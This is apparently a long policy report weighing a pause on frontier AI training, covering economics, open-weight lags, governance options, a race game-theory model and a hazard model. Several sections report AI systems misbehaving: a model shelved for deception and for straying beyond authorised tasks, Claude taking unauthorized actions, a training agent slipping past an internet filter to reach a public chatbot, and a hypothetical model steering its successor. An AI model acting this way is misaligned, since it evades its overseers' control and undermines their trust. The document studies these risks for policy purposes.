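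Productivity statistics still show little sign of a transformation. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI may be raising productivity while other causes slow its growth, and companies may be spending time on reorganising that will raise output later. But if AI were already doing a large share of the work, productivity would surely have risen more.

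One reason may be that a model can do well on tests and still not be a good employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which the organisation gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

So far, Narayanan and Kapoor look roughly right about productivity, though people are making a habit of using AI faster than their account would suggest. The evidence covers less than four years since ChatGPT's first anniversary, which is a short time to test a theory about decades.

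### How quickly a capability gets cheap

Falling prices are the main reason to expect adoption to speed up. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy was 30 cents in January 2025 and fell to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

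Prices for buyers have not fallen that fast. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses over 21,000 posted prices to build an index that adjusts for the quality of the models on sale. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%, compared with 92% for a 13-fold drop. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use more text to reach an answer, which cancelled out the lower price of each word. The results depend heavily on which tests are used. When Zhu removed those that models may have seen in training, the index moved by 0.49 log points a year.

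The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye ask what it costs to do an old task in the cheapest new way, while many customers pay for the newest models to do harder tasks. A reader of their article pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the price drop.

In Zhu's study, the price of the same model fell by only 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that did more for the money. A complete stop on training would remove that source of savings, so existing capabilities would probably get cheaper much more slowly, though companies with idle chips might cut prices to put them to use. A moratorium that stopped only the largest training runs would have less effect on prices, because developers could keep training small, cheap models to match older large ones.

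If training and chip production both continue, the supply of AI agents could become very large. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's Jason Li estimates the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once. Working nonstop, these agents would put in as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, the chips could run almost 2 billion agents. These are estimates of capacity, and nobody knows whether there would be enough useful work for so many agents. If six of the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for one employee, a hundred million copies of them would not match the work of that many people.

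### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that slow adoption of AI need not be reassuring. They describe how humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden jump in capabilities or any AI plotting to seize power.

The argument's starting point is that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems need human work to run. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

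For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI does the work instead, wages stop being the main way people get money, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. Competition drives this change, because a company that insists on close human oversight loses to one that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so the replacement happens sooner.

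States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and compliance with the law, and this has given even harsh governments some reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. A state that lives mostly off taxes on AI profits would need its citizens much less. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such ideas going without human believers.

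Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to stop this even if they saw it coming, because each loss of influence makes the others worse. For example, voters could ask for laws to protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend some of their profits on changing voters' minds.

The milder outcome the paper describes is relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but have less and less say. In the severe version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. A chart in the paper, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Suh (2024), shows wages rising as AI takes over more tasks, then collapsing shortly before it can do all of them. Good wages in 2026 would therefore fit both this theory and the optimistic one, which is a weakness in the theory as well as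 a reason for worry.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether people will keep a role in the work. Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will eventually consist of directing and controlling AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push out those human controllers. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor note, liability, professional codes and device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions over to a chatbot. These rules bind every hospital, so being careful doesn't put a hospital at a competitive disadvantage, but governments could choose to drop them.

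The claim about states is probably too strong. Norway has earned huge sums from oil for decades and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. This suggests a country with solid institutions can come to depend less on its taxpayers without abandoning them. Norway is weaker evidence about countries whose institutions are already weak, or about a change that takes away people's jobs as well as their importance as taxpayers.

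There is little direct evidence of disempowerment. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of language model users felt they were becoming overly dependent on AI for answers and 22% had felt manipulated. According to Epoch AI, Americans identify AI-made pictures from recent models only 54% of the time, compared with about 71% for early models. These figures fit a slow loss of control over culture, but they measure people's feelings and one skill, not who makes decisions. Many of the same users also said AI had helped them learn or make something better.

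The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on training continuing without a moratorium. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. A training moratorium in 2026 would probably prevent the severe outcome while it lasted, because existing models can't replace people at most jobs. It would do little to reduce people's dependence on those models.

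### Why companies release early, and why they sometimes wait

Competition pushes companies to release models soon after training them. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls by about 66% in each of the first few quarters. They suggest that a company can charge a premium only until its rivals catch up. If that pattern holds, a company that delays a model by three months could end up selling the same capability for about a third of the price. By Stewart's figures, annualised revenue in autumn 2026 was about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, so a delay could cost either of them billions.

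Developers sometimes restrict a new model out of caution. Because of a leap in hacking ability, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. Amodei writes that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), was more reserved. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

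On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Defenders therefore had a head start of about two months, not counting a government-ordered withdrawal later that June. Fable 5's safeguards also sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Stewart links to Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents stayed flat after the release. Perhaps the head start and the safeguards worked, or perhaps criminals, like everyone else, are slow to adopt new tools and the harm may only be delayed.

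OpenAI's case was different because the worry was the model's own behaviour rather than what users might do with it. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new top model.

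These short delays suggest that a company acting alone will give up weeks or a few months of sales for safety, but neither case shows whether it would give up a year. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block or reverse a release if independent tests find unacceptable risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Such a rule would cover competitors too, so the careful company would lose less by waiting.

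### What outsiders miss while a model stays inside

A company that holds back a model's release can still use the model internally. The public and regulators can then be judging AI by an older and weaker model than the one its developer relies on every day. Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring, so this kind of use is substantial.

The faster AI improves, the further public models fall behind internal ones during a given release delay. At the growth rates in the earlier example of a six-month cap, a developer that kept a model internal for six months would hide a 5.5-fold gain in effective compute, or about a 30-fold gain if progress were twice as fast. Until they learn of a new capability, security teams can't prepare for the attacks it makes possible and legislators can't respond to it.

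The greater danger is what the model does before its release. A company that uses it for AI research lets it help build its successor, which it could then influence, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Outsiders who first test a model at release would be checking it after any such influence had begun. Blocking the release would not prevent this unless the law counted internal use as deployment, although mandatory testing would at least let officials know that the model existed.

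The AI Futures Project's rule would make companies wait nine months before using a new model for AI research, but would let them sell it right away. The project points out that this would probably reverse the usual order, since the public would normally get a model before the company's researchers could use it in their work. That would help society respond in time, but customers would discover problems that those researchers might otherwise have found. The rule therefore suits models whose main danger is speeding up AI research better than models that are good at hacking.

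### How far behind open-weight models are

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anyone with the hardware can also remove its safeguards. The delay between a capability's first release and its appearance in an open-weight model therefore limits how long governments have to restrict it.

| What is compared | Open-weight lag | Source |
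|---|---|---|
| Overall test scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Overall test scores, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index, average gap | About 4 months | Mozilla |
| Length of tasks that agents can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Models that run on a consumer graphics card | A year or less | Epoch AI |

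The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a longer lag for hacking. The estimate for home computers comes from Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* and may have changed since.

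Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks each can handle. The best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can, and closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the gap is log₂ 1.74 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months. Open models have been doubling theirs every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That probably won't happen, because their developers learn much from closed models and will have less to copy as the gap narrows. Mozilla's long-standing interest in open software could bias its estimate, but Epoch AI's average is almost the same.

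These lags suggest how long a restriction like the one on Mythos Preview can remain effective. With a lag of six or seven months from April 2026, open-weight models would catch up in October or November. But Mythos Preview was ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, so open-weight developers may need until some time in 2027 to match that ability. A government that first noticed a dangerous capability a year after release would usually be too late to keep it out of open-weight models.

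A moratorium on training would also stop open-weight developers, if it reached them. If one had begun in December 2026, the capabilities that closed models had by about August would already have been available for download, while the newest would have stayed with a few companies that governments could regulate. Each month without a moratorium adds roughly another month of closed-model advances to what anyone can download. Capabilities that run on a home computer are even harder to restrict, because inspectors who monitor large data centres would never see them.

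The US government could instead try to stop developers from publishing model weights. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Narayanan opposes such restrictions because he thinks they make the shock much more sudden when a capability does spread. He and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that their argument is compatible with laws against the harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

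Resilience is a practical response to software flaws, since defenders can find and fix them in the months before an open-weight model catches up. It is a much less convincing response to biological weapons, because defenders cannot fix human vulnerability to them in six months. Amodei expects that biological risks may soon follow those in cybersecurity.

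## What do governments and companies do instead of a moratorium?

Governments and companies rely mostly on safety tests, published plans and voluntary promises. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two finished models, but the only known halts to frontier training were those companies imposed on themselves. Leaders who refuse to go further usually say that a country that stopped alone would lose the race to one that didn't. How good that reason is depends on how bad they think losing control of AI would be, and on whether their country is ahead or behind.

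### Four possible courses

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, and Scher later co-wrote its draft treaty. They rate each response on four dangers: loss of control to AI, misuse (such as terrorists making biological weapons), war between great powers, and bad lock-in (a harmful order that nobody can undo, such as a stable global dictatorship).

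| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who support the halt and call the other three courses reckless. Their comparison favours the halt because they rate a halt that works and list the difficulty of getting one separately, as a drawback, while they rate the national project with its likely failures included. A halt that several countries secretly ignored would surely carry a higher than "low" risk of loss of control.

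### Light-touch regulation

Under light-touch regulation, private companies develop AI and governments seldom interfere. This approach brings economic benefits quickly, provokes other countries less than a military project would, and needs no new institutions.

Barnett and Scher doubt that governments can leave AI development to private companies for long. They expect governments to step in once companies can build systems that help design new weapons. Until then, companies race each other, foreign spies steal their models, and open releases give dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them.

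Supporters of a light touch hope that defences will keep up. Buterin, who made a similar point about *AI 2027*, has proposed "defensive acceleration", or investing heavily in technologies that protect people. Barnett and Scher reply that threats of retaliation cannot deter a suicidal terrorist, so defenders would have to block every kind of attack, and biological weapons look much easier to make than to stop. That is a strong objection to relying on defence alone. But they also think that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at little cost, so defence is worth funding whichever course governments choose.

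### A US national project

In this scenario the US government takes charge of AI development. It might nationalise the companies, form a partnership with them or start its own project. It would try to keep powerful AI away from China and terrorists and to build superintelligence first, probably by automating AI research. If the resulting AI did what its developers wanted, the US could use it to shut down every rival project, imposing something like a moratorium on everyone else.

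Barnett and Scher base the scenario on writings by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and by Amodei. The main argument for it is that somebody will build superintelligence and a democracy should do it first. A single project could also apply the same safeguards everywhere and guard its models better than a dozen companies could, which explains the low rating for misuse.

They list seven ways the project could fail:

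- China overtakes the US.
- Dangerous capabilities leak to terrorists or hostile states.
- Rivals respond with sabotage or war.
- The project runs out of chips, or automated research stops paying off.
- The AI turns out to be misaligned.
- Superintelligence gives no decisive advantage, for example because it can't prevent nuclear retaliation.
- Officials use the AI to seize power, or voters reject what it would take to secure the world.

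A national project would have one advantage even for people who want a halt, because a government that became alarmed would have to stop only one developer instead of several.

### Mutual threats of sabotage

Countries could also slow each other down by force. If the US saw China nearing a dangerous capability, it might hack the training run, corrupt the model or, at the extreme, destroy the data centre. China could do the same to the US. If both sides believed the threats, neither would develop such capabilities, even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The sabotage itself has precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

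The arrangement is stable only if each country can detect and disrupt a rival's project before the project produces a decisive advantage. It also requires companies to protect their models well enough to keep terrorists out, while leaving foreign governments able to see what they are doing and sabotage it.

Countries could make the balance more stable by letting each other inspect data centres, or by dismantling some data centres so that a secret project would take longer. Barnett and Scher compare the dismantling to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed some of their warships. With enough of these measures, the arrangement would start to resemble a coordinated halt.

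Smaller training runs make sabotage less reliable. Barnett and Scher warned in 2025 that if an existing model needed only a little more training to gain a dangerous capability, other countries might get no warning. Anthropic's relatively small training runs in 2026 make that worry more serious. Threats of sabotage also would not stop two countries that trust each other from both building misaligned AI for the profits.

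### A halt that governments could switch on

Barnett and Scher ask governments for an "off switch", meaning the laws, inspectors and technical controls that would let them stop dangerous AI worldwide if they decided to. They propose this instead of an immediate stop because they think the political will to stop now is missing. People who disagree about the risk of extinction could still support an off switch, since the same controls would help against terrorism and theft.

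The paper acknowledges that a halt is not a complete strategy. A halt gains time, possibly decades, but someone still has to decide how development restarts. The paper gives a halt a medium rating for lock-in and concedes that the power to shut down computing worldwide could serve an authoritarian government.

### Why countries race

Critics of a moratorium often say that each country is better off racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a model of two countries that each choose to race or to pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary enormously.

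The model scores a safe win as 1 and a catastrophe as −C. A country that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner takes everything, W is 1 and the loser gets nothing. A country's expected payoff is then

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the chance that the country avoids catastrophe if it wins, and r is the same chance for its rival. Both are 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

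Suppose the two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is as much worse than losing as winning is better, so C = 1. With low uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1 on the model's scale), a country that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. Its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) ≈ 0.57. In each cell of the table, country A's payoff comes first.

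| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

A gets more by racing, whether B pauses (0.57 instead of 0.50) or races (0.28 instead of 0.06). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

### When self-interest favours a pause

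The result changes if leaders think a catastrophe would be worse. With C = 4 and everything else the same, the payoffs are:

| C = 4 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **A races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

Country A now does better to pause if country B pauses, but still does better to race if B races. Each country would pause if it were sure the other would too, so inspections and diplomacy could determine whether they both do.

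The change happens at C ≈ 1.6. Under the model's formula, a country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^−B) × P(lose) − 1

where s is the 0.85 of a racing country, P(lose) is the chance of losing if both make the same choice, and B, the speed gained by racing, is 1.5 here. That gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6. A similar formula shows that above about 8.9 a country should pause even if its rival races.

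Roussel and colleagues find that a pause becomes easier to justify when winning matters less. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the threshold would drop from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence has about the same effect, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

Whether a country should pause also depends on how far ahead or behind it is. If one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both are equally careful, it should pause once C exceeds about 1.4, even if the other races, because it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. The country behind should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. So in this model the country behind, which on most estimates is China, is harder to persuade to pause than the leader. American politicians usually argue the reverse, that the US can't stop because it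 is ahead.

These thresholds are low. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe means human extinction would surely put C far above 9, and so should want to pause alone. Leaders who keep racing probably doubt that the risk is 15%, or that a pause would reduce it. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump thinks fears of AI are overblown. A leader with that view would race in this model.

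The model's assumptions also favor pausing. If both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence with no risk, which is far more than a real moratorium could guarantee, and neither can cheat in secret. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that each country chooses only once and that there is no middle option of developing AI more carefully. Most governments and companies were debating that middle option in 2026.

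The paper's claim that leaders are coming to see AI as more dangerous is less convincing than its mathematics. The claim rests mainly on opinion polls, summits and government actions from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Still, the model shows that racing is not always in a country's interest.

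### What the White House did in 2026

US policy in 2026 mostly matched the light-touch scenario, with a brief move towards a national project in June. In May, Trump cancelled a signing event for an AI executive order because he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead, according to Newsday. The version he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary process for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release.

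Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July, and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order itself disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that companies now face one in practice. This was the strongest government intervention of the year, but it affected only finished models, and a withdrawal order does not stop a developer from training its next model.

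The rules behind such decisions remained secret. In September, the advocacy group ARI sent Trump a coalition letter asking him to publish the review framework (ARI, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Without published rules, a company can't know what would lead to another withdrawal, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally.

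In late September Trump agreed with Xi Jinping, China's president, to share information on AI dangers. After the visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes. But Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports.

A few days later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the accord says companies should set up:

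1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is unusual because it covers training as well as release, but it creates no legal duties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". It also doesn't name a result that would require a company to stop. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as a finished achievement.

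### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out which safety measures the company needed at each level of AI capability. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. It removed this commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

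Anthropic's argument is based on the same race problem, but between companies rather than countries. It thought that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Reaching a capability threshold triggered expensive measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive to avoid declaring that it had reached one.

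Anthropic's new policy replaces the promise with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. Anthropic will still adopt stronger protections if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The old policy let the company relax its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without them. Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then.

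### Companies pause anyway

Within six months of dropping the promise, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by September, though some high-risk environments remained closed until staff reviewed them or installed better monitoring. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August.

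OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, not just before release, if a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability. In August the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the framework's April 2025 version, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decision. The leaders who decide whether to delay a model would therefore also have to explain the delay to customers and investors.

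OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. It stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system works only inside OpenAI, which decides whether to use it.

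Most of these pauses came after something went wrong. Anthropic's old promise tied a pause to what a model could do, so that the pause would come before the model did any harm.

Anthropic's next delay came before any new incident. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees moved from frontier development to safety projects. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, so the company was willing to risk annoying its new shareholders.

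Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The lasting effect on capabilities may be smaller. If about half of the delay persists, as in the earlier example of a six-month cap, Anthropic's later models would be delayed by about three weeks, or somewhat more because it reassigned researchers.

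### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could soon check some of these decisions. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

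Evaluators embedded in a company can discover that it is ignoring its own rules, which an outside auditor who sees only finished models might miss. They can't stop a training run. Their influence comes from what they publish, and it depends on companies continuing to give them access.

### State laws and federal bills

State laws are binding but mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, equal to around eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its annualised rate of about $65 billion. Illinois will require annual independent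 audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first among the states.

Three federal proposals go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None had become law by early December.

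Amodei's proposal comes close to a moratorium, although he rejects one. He wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The main difference from MIRI's draft is that Amodei expects companies to meet the conditions quickly.

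The table compares the main restraints by how much force they have.

| Restraint | Is it binding? | Training or release? | Who can stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February | No; the company can rewrite it | Both | Anthropic |
| June order on sharing models | Voluntary on paper | Release | The developer |
| Forced withdrawal of two models, June | Yes | Finished models only | The developer |
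| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | No | Training; also evaluation and tool use in September | OpenAI |
| White House accord, September | "Morally" | Both | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators, from October | By agreement with each company | Both, as observers | The developer |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | No | Training | Anthropic |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes, with the last two from 2027 | Mainly disclosure and audits | The developer |
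| The three federal bills | Only if Congress passes them | Release; the SAFE AI Act also covers the pace of progress | Possibly a federal regulator |

### Can companies police themselves?

Critics of this system think the companies have too much control over it. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the accord is of little use if executives can ignore it. The board committee might help, but its members answer to the same shareholders as the executives.

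There is also a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry ends up controlling the rules meant for it. The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord says that governments might later turn its measures into law. Williams and Freund note that company safety frameworks have already served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act. This gave legislators a workable starting point, but a company that weakens its own policy may also weaken the next law.

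Voluntary measures could replace binding ones. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei instead thinks federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further.

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that companies understand their systems best. In September, an agent got past OpenAI's internet filter, and nobody outside the company could have noticed. OpenAI stopped the run and published an account of it. The company deserves credit for that, but the incident also shows how much the public depends on a company's willingness to report its own mistakes. Stronger government powers have dangers too. Amodei warns against heavy-handed regulation, and Anthropic's experience in June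 suggests that officials may use such powers without explaining the rules.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Opponents of restraint worry more about China. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a US moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The writer pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company that had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues quote this argument as a typical case against stopping. Amodei shares part of the worry, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

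This objection is much stronger against a national halt than against one company's pause. If Anthropic waits six weeks, OpenAI or Google can take the lead and the US loses little. Anthropic bears most of the loss, which helps explain why companies would rather have a law that also binds their rivals.

A law would slow all the companies. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which is between a quarter and three quarters of the US lead if the AI Futures Project is right that the lead is four to eight months. The US would lose less of its lead than that, because companies could keep doing research with their older models while they waited.

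Some restraint may even protect America's lead. Anthropic is using part of its delay to secure its model weights, and a country that steals a frontier model's weights catches up at once, however fast its rival was moving. Barnett and Scher expect that companies left to themselves will not be able to keep out state hackers by the time they build very advanced AI. If that is right, a few weeks spent on security could preserve more of the lead than the delay gives up.

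## Does continuing without a moratorium raise the risk of catastrophe?

Continuing without a moratorium probably raises the risk of catastrophe, as long as safety research makes AI less dangerous and developers keep doing it during the moratorium. In one detailed model, two rival countries that race to build advanced AI face an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% if both pause for two years. These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, and changing one assumption raises them to 99% and 79%. The case for continuing is strongest for people who think the risk is about 1% or lower, or that safety research achieves almost nothing.

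### How to calculate the danger

Humanity has never lost control of advanced AI, so researchers cannot estimate the risk from past cases. They can only state what they think makes a loss of control more or less likely and calculate what follows. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, did this in three connected papers in autumn 2026. Gan had Anthropic's Claude derive the algebra and write the simulations, and checked its work.

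*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) follows AI through takeoff, from the automation of software engineering to AI that exceeds top human experts in every field. The catastrophe it considers is a loss of human control over AI, which can happen in two ways. State hazard is the danger that a model already in use might act against its developer's wishes, which it has more chances to do the longer people use it. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. This hazard depends on how much capability the developer adds, regardless of how long that takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014.

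Safety research reduces both hazards. Gan treats its results as a stock of knowledge that builds up over time, so that what researchers learn from today's models also protects people from later ones. The formula is

λ = (h + k × v) × exp(−S)

where λ is the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability, v is the capability gained per month, and S is safety knowledge. Both h and k rise as AI becomes more capable. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger.

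Adding up λ over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of P ≈ 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

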